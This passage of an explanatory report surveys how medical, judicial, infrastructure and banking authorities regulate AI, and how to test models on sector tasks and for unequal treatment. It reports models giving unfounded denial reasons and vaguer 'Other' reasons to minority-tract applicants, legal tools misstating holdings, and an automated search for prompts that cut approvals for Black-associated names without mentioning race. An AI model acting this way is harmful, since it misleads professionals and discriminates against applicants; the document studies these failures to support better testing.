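4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removed an incentive to pad a correct recommendation with worse alternatives. It also made the fourth condition more important, because a doctor who sees a single answer has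 less reason to look for another.

The law does not mention generative models, so they face the same conditions as other software. The first condition, that the software not analyse medical images, is easy for a multimodal model to breach. A hospital's model could suggest treatments from a radiologist's written report and remain outside device regulation, but if a doctor gives it the X-ray itself, it is analysing a medical image. The FDA also treats a photograph of a rash as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A text-only tool can therefore become a device when its provider promotes a feature for attaching pictures.

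The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. The model can write a fluent explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer, so a doctor who reads the explanation may not be reviewing the basis for the recommendation. A provider has a better case if the software shows the guideline passages and test results behind the recommendation, and the doctor can reach the same conclusion from them. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the professional has too little time for that review.

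The exclusion applies only to software for professionals. Software that advises patients can be a device if its provider intends it to diagnose or treat, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk tools. In November 2025, its advisers met to discuss generative AI for mental health, including chatbots that act as therapists. The FDA had not authorised any such device by then.

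Device regulation usually doesn't cover two large areas. One is general-purpose chatbots whose providers make no medical claims, even if millions of people ask them about chest pain. The other is administrative software. This may include a tool that turns a consultation into a written note, although a note that leaves out an allergy can lead to the patient being injured at the next appointment.

### Guidance for judges

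Guidance for judges usually lists tasks, and no court authority has a table like the IMDRF's. The guidance differs most on how much judges may use AI in work on the evidence and the judgment.

In England and Wales, the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) lists summarising long texts, preparing presentations and administrative work such as emails as potentially useful tasks for AI. Judges should take care that summaries are accurate. The guidance does not recommend using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that turns up new information the judge cannot verify. Judges remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name. They must not put private information about a case into a public chatbot.

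The Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, took a stricter approach in its November 2024 guidelines for judges. Under these guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons for a judgment, to assess or analyse evidence in preparation for one, or to edit or proofread a draft judgment. By contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines would keep a tool that only polishes the style of a finished judgment out of the EU's high-risk class.

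The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance in July 2025. It allows courts to use and experiment with AI, but warns against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases, and recommends that users verify its output. Individual courts can set their own policies within this guidance, so judges in different districts may be allowed to use AI for different tasks.

The English approach depends heavily on checking. A judge has to read the file to make sure that a summary has left nothing out, so the summary saves little time. A judge who has already read the file can check the summary from memory and use it to find things again. The New South Wales rule avoids the problem by keeping AI away from the evidence, but this also rules out some safe and useful help, such as an index of who said what.

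Two American cases suggest that a list of permitted tasks is not enough. In July 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew orders that contained serious errors. The judges later told a Senate committee chair that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI tools, and that the drafts were issued before the usual review. A rule against delegating decisions would not have prevented this, because neither judge had meant to delegate one. A court needs a control over publication, such as software that blocks an order's release until the judge has approved the final text.

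Guidance for judges also gives little help to the ministry or court service that buys a system. It does not specify how many omissions are acceptable, who should check for them before the system is used, or who should watch for summaries that favour one side. Appeals can correct individual mistakes that somebody finds, but no appeal court is responsible for testing the software.

### Guidance for infrastructure

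The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops voluntary standards and guidance. In April 2026 it announced a "profile", a version of its general framework for AI risk adapted to critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short concept note, sets out what the profile should contain. The profile would help operators choose ways to manage risk and then tell their suppliers what they require. NIST does not seem to have published a draft by early December.

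The concept note lists needs that are stricter in infrastructure than elsewhere, but it does not divide uses into risk levels. These needs include deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It degrades gracefully if a fault makes it less useful but not dangerous, and it is fail-safe if a complete failure leaves the equipment in a safe state.

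Language models meet some of these needs poorly. A control-room assistant may rank the same alarms differently each time, and its explanations may be unreliable. The utility can meet other needs with the software around the model. For example, if the assistant stops responding, the screen can return to the plain alarm log. The system then degrades gracefully, as long as operators still practise working from the log.

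Sheh and Stanley also give examples of systems that the profile might cover. One is a plant monitoring system that is hardened against hostile input and monitored for conditions outside those in which engineers verified it. At the utility, for instance, the assistant would give a warning when a storm produced more alarms per minute than any test did. Another is a diagnostic assistant with a "bill of materials", a list of its components, so that operators can trace and audit its recommendations. But the note is a request for use cases, common problems and gaps in existing guidance, so its list is a plan of work, and a utility cannot use it to judge whether a given system is safe enough.

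More specific advice had come out in December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as breakers and pumps. The agencies set out four principles:

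- understand AI and its particular risks, and train staff in them
- consider whether AI is the right tool for the task, including the security of the data and the role of suppliers
- establish governance, with testing before and during use
- build in oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, so that people can step in

The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They recommend that data flow from the control network to the AI where possible, so that the AI has no persistent access to that network. They also warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

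The advice on data flow is easy to apply, because an engineer can see whether a connection runs both ways. The rule on safety decisions is harder to apply, because a model can affect safety without making a formal decision. Opening a breaker is clearly a safety decision, but if a model ranks an alarm eleventh on a screen that shows ten, the operator may never see the alarm and so not act on it. The utility could treat a ranking as a safety decision whenever the operator is unlikely to look past it. This is another reason to let ordinary software place the most serious alarms.

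Like NIST's work, the principles are not binding. They focus on security and reliability, so they barely address who loses power when something goes wrong. A utility could follow all four and still restore power last to a district with many ventilator users.

### The four deployments under their sectors' tests

The table assumes an American health service, utility and national bank, and a court in England.

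| Deployment | Result under the sector's own test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage assistant | Outside SR 26-2, although OCC examiners may treat it as high in consequence | No required checks designed for language models |
| Triage chatbot | IMDRF category III, and outside the FDA's exclusion | Providers can avoid the test by making no medical claims |
| Case-file assistant | A potentially useful task, if the judge checks the summary | Nobody has to test for omissions |
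| Control-room assistant | Acceptable with oversight and a fallback, if it makes no safety decisions | No definition of a safety decision, and no binding rule |

The mortgage assistant has the weakest guidance relative to the harm it can do. Established guidance on validation would cover a simple scorecard for the same loans, but not a language model that replaces it. A bank would be sensible to apply SR 26-2 to the assistant voluntarily. Its main ideas transfer well, especially independent challenge and comparison with real outcomes. Comparing outcomes needs care because a bank sees whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but never learns whether those it refused would have done so. To find wrongful refusals, it would need officers to recheck a sample of refused files.

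The triage chatbot falls into category III because a stroke is critical and triage drives clinical management. Most of its conversations will be about colds and sprains, but software that covers several medical conditions takes the category of the most serious one. If a nurse had to approve the advice, the chatbot would stay in category III, since the medical condition and the role of the information would be the same. The nurse's approval would help with the FDA's third condition, because a professional would now receive the recommendation. The fourth would still be a problem in urgent cases, such as a patient with a numb arm.

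The same case-file assistant would be much harder to justify in New South Wales, because choosing which parts of a witness statement belong in a summary is close to analysing evidence. The two jurisdictions disagree about the judge's role, and better software would not settle that. An English court could reduce the risk by withholding the summary until the judge has read the file once, at least when someone's liberty is at stake.

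The plain alarm log on the second screen is the control-room assistant's fallback, so it is no longer optional. The utility also needs drills where the operator works without the assistant, because a fallback that nobody has practised may fail when it is needed.

None of these authorities gives an acceptable error rate for the four tasks. A bank examiner can ask whether the bank tested its assistant, and a judge can promise to check a summary, but neither has a number to compare the result with. The organisation has to choose an acceptable rate and defend it, so it needs to know how often the model fails at the actual work.

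## Testing accuracy on the sector's own tasks

General benchmarks seldom show how often a model will fail at a particular job. A model that passes a bar exam knows a good deal of law, but a court that wants it to summarize case files also needs to know how often its summaries leave out something that would change the judge's decision.

### Building a test for one use

For the court's case-file assistant, an assessor would start with a random sample of closed files from the courts that will use it, including bad scans and handwritten notes. But a random sample contains few dangerous cases. If a witness withdraws a statement in 2% of files, a sample of 300 will include about six such files, too few to show how often the assistant misses a withdrawal. The assessor can add another 100 files with withdrawn statements but should report their results separately, because including them would distort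 the overall error rate.

The assessor should define the error categories before anyone sees an output, because people are tempted to excuse mistakes afterwards. An error might count as serious if it could change the judge's decision, moderate if it would make the judge recheck the case file, and minor if it affects only the style. Refusals need their own category because they waste time but don't mislead anyone.

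The reference answer for each file is a list of facts that any good summary must contain. Two lawyers can draw up separate lists, and a third can settle the differences. Graders who don't know which model wrote each summary then compare it with the list. The assessor reports the rate of each kind of error for each type of case, because a single average could hide bad results on bail behind good ones on unpaid invoices.

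*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that when a model's output cites legal sources, graders should check not only whether each source exists but also whether it supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and type of court. Checking only for existence would miss, for example, a real ruling that a higher court has since overturned.

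### How a more accurate model can be worse

Suppose two models each summarise 1,000 files, with these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct summaries | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |
| Minor errors, such as a letter with the wrong date | 20 | 75 |
| Serious errors, such as a missing withdrawal | 30 | 5 |

Model A is more accurate, but it makes six times as many serious errors. If one serious error is as bad as k minor ones, Model A's weighted error total is 20 + 30k and Model B's is 75 + 5k, so Model B is better whenever k is above 2.2. The value of k should be far higher than that, because a wrong date wastes a minute of the judge's time, while a missing withdrawal could lead to a defendant losing their liberty.

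Real models differ in the same way. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 questions from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five holdings, or points of law, the court cited it for. Demir then made a second version with a "none of these" option, and in 1,670 questions replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

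On the original questions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.2% and Perplexity's pplx-decider, which returns probabilities instead of text, scored 88.1%. A buyer who compared only these scores would not see that pplx-decider was more likely to pick a wrong holding when the right one was missing (56.5% of the time, against 37.8% for Gemini).

When Demir ran the test in October 2026, the six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86% of these cases. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, did worst. Most of the six were small, cheap models on a low reasoning setting, so the strongest current models may do better.

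Demir scores each system as k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. A review is unnecessary when a person has to check a question although the right holding was there. Gemini alone produced 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews per 100 questions. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider agreed cut wrong citations to 9.4 but raised unnecessary reviews to 12.7. If both errors count equally, Gemini alone is slightly better, at 21.4 against 22.1. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, the pair is much better, at 59.7 against 95.0. Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research, so the lawyer or firm that uses the tool has to choose it.

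### Legal research tools since 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of commercial legal research tools, and its design is still worth copying, though its results are now out of date. The researchers put 202 questions to three products between March and May 2024. All three used retrieval, in which software searches a legal database and the model writes its answer from the documents found. The researchers registered their questions publicly in advance, so they could not keep only the ones that the tools got wrong.

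Of the questions, 80 covered general legal research, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise that the tool should have corrected. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without a source counted as incomplete.

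| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, it gave a real case that someone else had decided. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated the opposite of what a court had held. Such errors are harder to catch than an invented case, because a lawyer who looks up the citation will find a real case.

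Later tests use different questions, so their rates can't be compared with these to show a trend. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. LawNext's *Vals AI’s latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI tools beat the lawyers who served as a baseline. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, did not opt in. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. When vendors can withhold their scores, the published ones probably make the market look better than it is.

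In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the two market leaders, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular US states have particular rules on unemployment insurance. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, but they made opposite mistakes. Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes 596 times, against 97 for Lexis+ AI, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules in the reference answers, against 91% for Westlaw AI.

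For a lawyer who will read every statute the tool lists, Westlaw AI's errors mostly waste time. Lexis+ AI's errors are more dangerous, because the lawyer will never look up a rule that the tool says does not exist. Lexis+ AI would therefore be the worse choice for this lawyer, despite its higher accuracy score. Westlaw AI was at a disadvantage in the test because it accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the context.

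The reference answers were unreliable too. They came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile over more than six months. Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop. It scored 83%, and 181 of its answers appeared to report rules that didn't exist. The researchers then read the statutes and found that 135 of those answers were correct and that the government's lawyers had missed the rules. Counting those answers as correct raised STARA's score to 92%.

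The researchers did this full check only for STARA, so its corrected score is not comparable with the commercial systems' scores. A smaller check suggests that Westlaw AI would have gained little from a full check, since only 5 of 47 similar answers proved correct. An assessor should recheck the reference whenever an answer from any model in the comparison differs from it.

A system's error rate also depends on whether the assessor counts claims or answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems on questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. On the data protection questions, only 1.5% of the individual claims made by the best combination, which used GPT-5, lacked support. But its answers averaged about 18 claims each, and 20.1% of the answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted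 claim. A vendor could quote either figure, but the rate per answer is usually closer to what a lawyer needs, because one bad claim can spoil a whole piece of advice.

The ranking of the systems also depended on the kind of error. With a different search method, GPT-5 gave more answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim (36.2%), but fewer with a contradicted claim (5.3% against 10.7%). The contradiction figures need some caution because, for the best system, the civil-code results show more answers with contradicted claims than with contradicted or unsupported ones, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

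### Counting invented citations in court

Courts provide a different kind of evidence when they catch invented citations. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

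The total tripled in 11 months, but the number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, largely credits better models and tools for the apparent decline.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. Demir cites a benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in which invented citations did not fall steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024. Models released since then may be better, but lawyers may also have become more careful. Some of the decline may also disappear, because the counts for recent quarters will probably grow as more cases are found. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, while the database grew by 1,622, which suggests that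 more than 200 of the additions were older cases found late.

The errors may also be getting harder to detect. Of the 2,203 cases in the database on 19 October, Demir counts 933 in which someone cited a real source for something it does not support. A clerk can discover in a minute that a cited case does not exist, but must read a real one to find out that it does not support the claim. If models invent fewer cases and misuse more real ones, the count could fall while the harm stays the same.

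The count shows that courts in dozens of countries have found these errors. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easiest to obtain.

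A British collection has the same limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October, of which 64% concern people without lawyers and 18% lawyers. Lee, a barrister, warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI, and that the shares do not show which group makes more errors. If people without lawyers file far more AI-drafted documents, they could account for most of the entries even with a lower error rate.

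### Medical images

A multimodal model can score well on questions about medical images without making much use of the images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with one or more images. Without the images, scores fell sharply on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but stayed fairly stable on those from the medical journal JAMA.

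Many of the JAMA questions could therefore probably be answered from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read a scan. Models with similar scores on the complete questions also scored differently from each other once the images were removed. The original scores did not show this difference in how much each model relied on the images.

A hospital can use the same method on its own test by running every question once without the image and giving little weight to those the model still gets right. It can also swap in another patient's scan and leave the text unchanged. If the model reports the same fracture when the new scan shows none, it is relying on the text.

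*Medical-Checklist* (July 2026) changes the text instead. A model sees one image with two captions and has to choose the correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers tested four specialised medical models and concluded that the models may not understand images correctly, despite doing very well on ordinary medical image questions.

*ClinEdge* (2026), from October, is a harder test that uses 32 unusual cases from real patients, mostly in orthopaedics and radiology. Experienced medical professionals graded the answers of seven AI products on four weighted criteria and separately decided whether each answer passed. The researchers used the graders' notes to list 18 recurring types of failure, which a hospital could use to define errors in its own test. Because the cases were chosen to be unusual, a failure rate on them would overstate how often the products fail on routine scans.

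Having doctors grade a model's answers also doesn't show how well doctors would do on the same task. A model that misses 8% of fractures does poorly if radiologists miss 2% of them on the same scans, but well if they miss 12%. For a fair comparison, the radiologists need the same images, patient history and time limit that they would have at work, and graders should not know which answers came from the model.

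### Choosing the right thing to predict

A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. This matters when an organisation asks a language model to build a statistical tool, such as one that predicts which families need help. In their November study *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic avoid one such mistake.

The mistake arises because past decisions change the outcomes in the records. When a child-welfare hotline investigates a call, the family may receive services that make the child safer. A tool trained on all past cases will rate similar children as low risk, and the hotline may ignore calls about children who need the same help.

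In the paper's notation, X is what the hotline knows about a child, T is 1 if it investigated and 0 if it did not, and Y is the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the child would have had without an investigation. The hotline needs the expected value E[Y(0) | X], but a tool trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X]. One remedy is to train only on cases without an investigation:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

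This works under two main assumptions. First, among children with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate must be unrelated to how they would have fared without an investigation. Second, every kind of child must have had some chance of not being investigated.

Zhang and Coston asked each model for code and an explanation in three settings: child welfare, enrolment in a health-care programme, and job training. They varied the guidance in the request and sent each version 30 times per setting, which produced 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the code aimed at the right target. The six older models, tested in August 2026, included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The five newer ones, from September, were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

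| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method all stated | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
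| Target, assumption and method all stated | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models can clearly solve the problem, but they often don't apply the solution unless the request mentions it. Without guidance, 57% of their child-welfare responses described the problem in the explanation but left it in the code. Most of these responses warned that the code did not predict what would happen without intervention, so a careful reader would have noticed the problem, but someone who only ran the code would not.

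The study covers only one kind of mistake, and the researchers did not run the code or observe analysts using it. Still, the remedy takes little effort. The person making the request should write down what the tool must predict and which decision the prediction assumes, then check which records the code uses.

A bank has a version of this problem because it can train a model only on past borrowers. The model's predictions carry over to new applicants only if the files record everything that influenced the original lending decisions. If loan officers also relied on impressions from interviews, the model may misjudge the kind of applicants they used to turn away.

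### What can make a test misleading

A model trained on the test cases may have memorised the answers. Demir checked this by showing models only the citation of a case, without the passage. The strongest models still chose the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing. Hiding the names and citations lowered scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so the models had memorised many of the cases, but their scores depended little on recognising them.

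Zhang and Coston renamed variables and slightly changed the numbers in their published datasets, but the models still named the source in some responses. The models did best on the job training task, which uses a dataset famous among researchers, and Zhang and Coston suspect that having seen it in training helped. The safest remedy is to test on cases that were never public, as *ClinEdge* does by keeping 28 of its 32 cases private. A court can use its own unpublished files, but its contract should stop the provider from training on them.

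Exam questions are complete and use the correct terms, unlike questions from real users, who leave out facts and misunderstand the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may build its answer on a mistaken legal premise from a person without a lawyer. Das and colleagues found that questions associated with legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those associated with citizens or officials. An assessor should therefore take questions from the people who will use the system and keep their spelling, gaps and wrong assumptions.

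**Grading by another model.** Expert grading is slow, so many researchers have a language model do it. Magesh and colleagues graded by hand and had a fourth person grade 48 answers again without seeing the first grades. The two sets matched 85.4% of the time. Some matches happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

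Kappa was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An assessor can check a model grader the same way, by having experts grade a sample without seeing the model's grades.

Zhang and Coston used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. It agreed with one of the researchers on whether the code aimed at the right target in 104 of 105 responses from the newer models, but agreement was lower on some questions about the explanations. Opus 4.8 was also one of the models tested, so it graded some of its own responses. It is better to use a grader from a different developer, and to have people make the judgements on which the grader and the experts often disagree.

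A model may answer the same case differently when the wording changes. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on rewritten medical cases. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score on one of the study's measures by 39%. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgement.

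All four models were more consistent at recognising urgency, where rewriting changed about 5% of their answers. That is encouraging for a triage chatbot, but 5% is still high for emergencies such as strokes. The chatbot's test should include several versions of each serious case, such as calm, frightened and rambling, and count the case as passed only if every version gets safe advice.

A product's settings can change its answers. Afane and colleagues put 24 questions to Lexis+ AI in two modes, one covering all the states at once and one covering three at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy was higher in the narrower mode, at 83% compared with 66%. An assessor should test the system in the mode that staff will use, and record the mode, the model version and the date.

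## Testing whether similar people get different outcomes

An overall error rate does not show who is affected by the errors. If a mortgage assistant wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, the bank also needs to know whether most of them come from the same group. Comparing approval rates between groups cannot settle this, because the groups may also differ in income, debts and savings. A paired test avoids the problem by comparing the assistant's decisions on two applications that are identical except for the applicant's group.

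### How a paired test works

The assessor carries out four steps:

1. Take a real application.
2. Copy it and change one feature that should not affect the outcome, such as the applicant's name. The two versions are a counterfactual pair.
3. Run both versions through the system separately, with the settings that staff use.
4. Repeat this for many applications and count the pairs whose outcomes differ, keeping the two directions apart.

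The table shows invented results for 1,000 pairs of applications. In each pair, the first version has a name common among Black Americans, and the second has a name common among white Americans.

| | Second version denied | Second version approved |
|---|---|---|
| First version denied | 240 | 60 |
| First version approved | 30 | 670 |

The model denies 300 applications in the first version and 270 in the second, a gap of 3 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce such a gap. It uses only the 90 pairs with different outcomes:

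(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

If the name had no effect, those 90 pairs should split roughly evenly. A statistic above 3.84 would then occur in only 5% of tests, and one of 10 or more in about 0.2%, so the name probably matters.

The same gap can be much weaker evidence. If the differing pairs split 230 to 200, the gap is still 3 points, but the statistic is only 2.1, which could easily be due to chance. If they split 45 to 45, there is no gap, even though the decision changed with the name for 90 applicants. An assessor should report both the gap and the number of differing pairs.

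The method also works for outputs other than approvals. For the court's case-file assistant, an assessor could change the defendant's name and compare how often the summaries for each name leave out a key fact.

### A mortgage audit with real applications

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) reports a paired test of 8,373 real mortgage applications from five US states. Lenders had denied all of them in 2023 and reported their reasons to the government. Each application came from a census tract (a small statistical neighbourhood) with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population.

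For each application, the researchers found a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They then copied the application, changing only the tract's relative income and its share of minority residents and keeping the applicant's own income, loan and debts the same.

Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then approved or denied each version. When they denied one, they chose from the nine official reasons for denial. The researchers used four prompts, one plain and three with an added instruction against bias, and collected 267,936 responses in all. The table shows how much more often each model denied the minority-tract version, in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

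| Model | Plain prompt | "Ignore the neighbourhood" | "Obey fair-lending law" | "You are a compliance examiner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

With the plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B had a statistically significant gap in all 15 combinations. The largest was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic tracts in New York, where the model denied about 55% of the minority-tract versions and 34% of the copies. The finance model, a version of Llama trained further on financial text, had significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen had them in 11. Mistral had significant gaps in only two, and both were small.

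Mistral would therefore pass an audit of approvals, but its reasons for denial differed considerably between versions of the same application. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic tract in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the copy. It chose "Other" for 51.3% of the minority-tract versions and 7.7% of the copies. Unlike a reason such as debt, "Other" gives an applicant nothing specific to fix before reapplying.

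Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. The finance model cited problems with credit history more often in minority tracts, although the prompt contained no credit history. Llama-3.1-8B cited poor collateral more often, although the size of the loan relative to the value of the house was the same in both versions.

The instructions against bias had uneven effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap, but the same instruction slightly widened Qwen's. Prompting the model to act as a compliance examiner widened the gap for both Llama models.

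The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. When told to obey fair-lending law, Qwen gave minority-tract applicants fewer specific reasons and chose "Other" more often. Across the four models, the number of combinations with a significant gap in the use of "Other" rose from 20 to 35 out of 60. A bank that adds such an instruction needs to run the paired test again, because the instruction may make the problem worse or harder to see.

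### How far the mortgage results apply

These models are much smaller than the ones a bank would probably choose today. They also lacked the credit scores, savings and employment history that a real underwriter would have. Without this information, a model may rely more on the applicant's neighbourhood.

The sample contained only applications that lenders had denied. Many were presumably borderline, so a small influence could change the decision. Strong applicants would more often be approved in both versions, so the average gap among all applicants would probably be smaller.

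Another weakness is that Agarwal and colleagues matched tract income only to within 10% and showed the model each tract's actual figure, so part of a gap could come from a slightly richer or poorer neighbourhood. They also used a single chat format that was not the models' own, which may have weakened the instructions against bias.

A bank can and should remove the minority share from the prompt. The audit does not show how the model would then respond, given only an address from which it may infer that share.

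### Earlier lending audits

In two earlier audits, researchers stated the applicant's race directly. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues created 6,000 experimental applications from 1,000 real ones, varying race and credit score, and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. They also explored changing the prompt as a remedy.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, measured interest rates instead of approvals. They gave five open models from July 2024 the same 197 simulated applicants, once as white and once as Black. When the applications listed only race and a credit score, the average gap ranged from 97 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in favour of Black applicants to 59 basis points against them. When the applications also listed income, debts and loan details, all five models gave Black applicants higher rates, by 5 to 32 basis points.

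The fuller applications narrowed the gap for three of the five models and widened it for two. This gives some support to the idea that applications with little information exaggerate bias, but a bank cannot assume that more data will correct the bias in its own model.

The researchers then replaced race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which is overwhelmingly white. The gaps with full applications fell to between 1 and 16 basis points. On a loan of $285,000, the average in their data, 16 basis points would add about $450 in interest in the first year. The two universities also differ in religion and region, so race may not explain the whole gap.

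Both studies tested models that are no longer current, but their designs still matter because they show that the result depends on how race is conveyed to the model. Cook and Kazinnik also warned that instructions in a prompt may mask bias without removing it, which is consistent with what happened to the reasons for denial in the 2026 audit.

### Bias behind fair decisions

A model can pass a paired test and still contain information about race that could affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied this at the Bank of England with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs had different outcomes, with 12 favouring the white-associated name and 10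 the Black-associated name, which gives a McNemar statistic of 0.18.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated the average difference between these numbers for the white-associated and Black-associated versions of the applications, amplified it, and added it to the middle layers' numbers while the model handled new applications. The model then denied nearly all of 32 white-associated applications that it had originally approved. Shifting the numbers in the opposite direction turned few denials of Black-associated applications into approvals.

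Differences between two names from the same racial group had much less effect, so the result does not come just from changing a name. But lenders don't ordinarily amplify a model's internal numbers, and the experiment does not show that any applicant would be harmed.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to practice, a second model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-associated names without mentioning race. The first of four searches produced an instruction to favour applicants whose overall presentation, including name and region, resembled that of the bank's most successful past borrowers. With that instruction, approval rates were 37.6% for white-associated names and 10.0% for Black-associated names. The weakest of the four searches produced a gap of less than 2 percentage points.

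A manager could write something similar with no bad intent, for example by asking for customers who "fit our usual profile". So the bank should repeat the paired test whenever the prompt changes, even if the model stays the same.

Tripathy and Buckmann also found equal treatment across names in Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gaps in the neighbourhood audit. A good result on names therefore does not guarantee equal treatment on other features. Because the two studies used different prompts and applications, they do not prove that neighbourhoods affect this model more than names do. An assessor should vary each feature in the bank's files that might reveal a person's background, including address, school and employer.

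### Tests of more recent models

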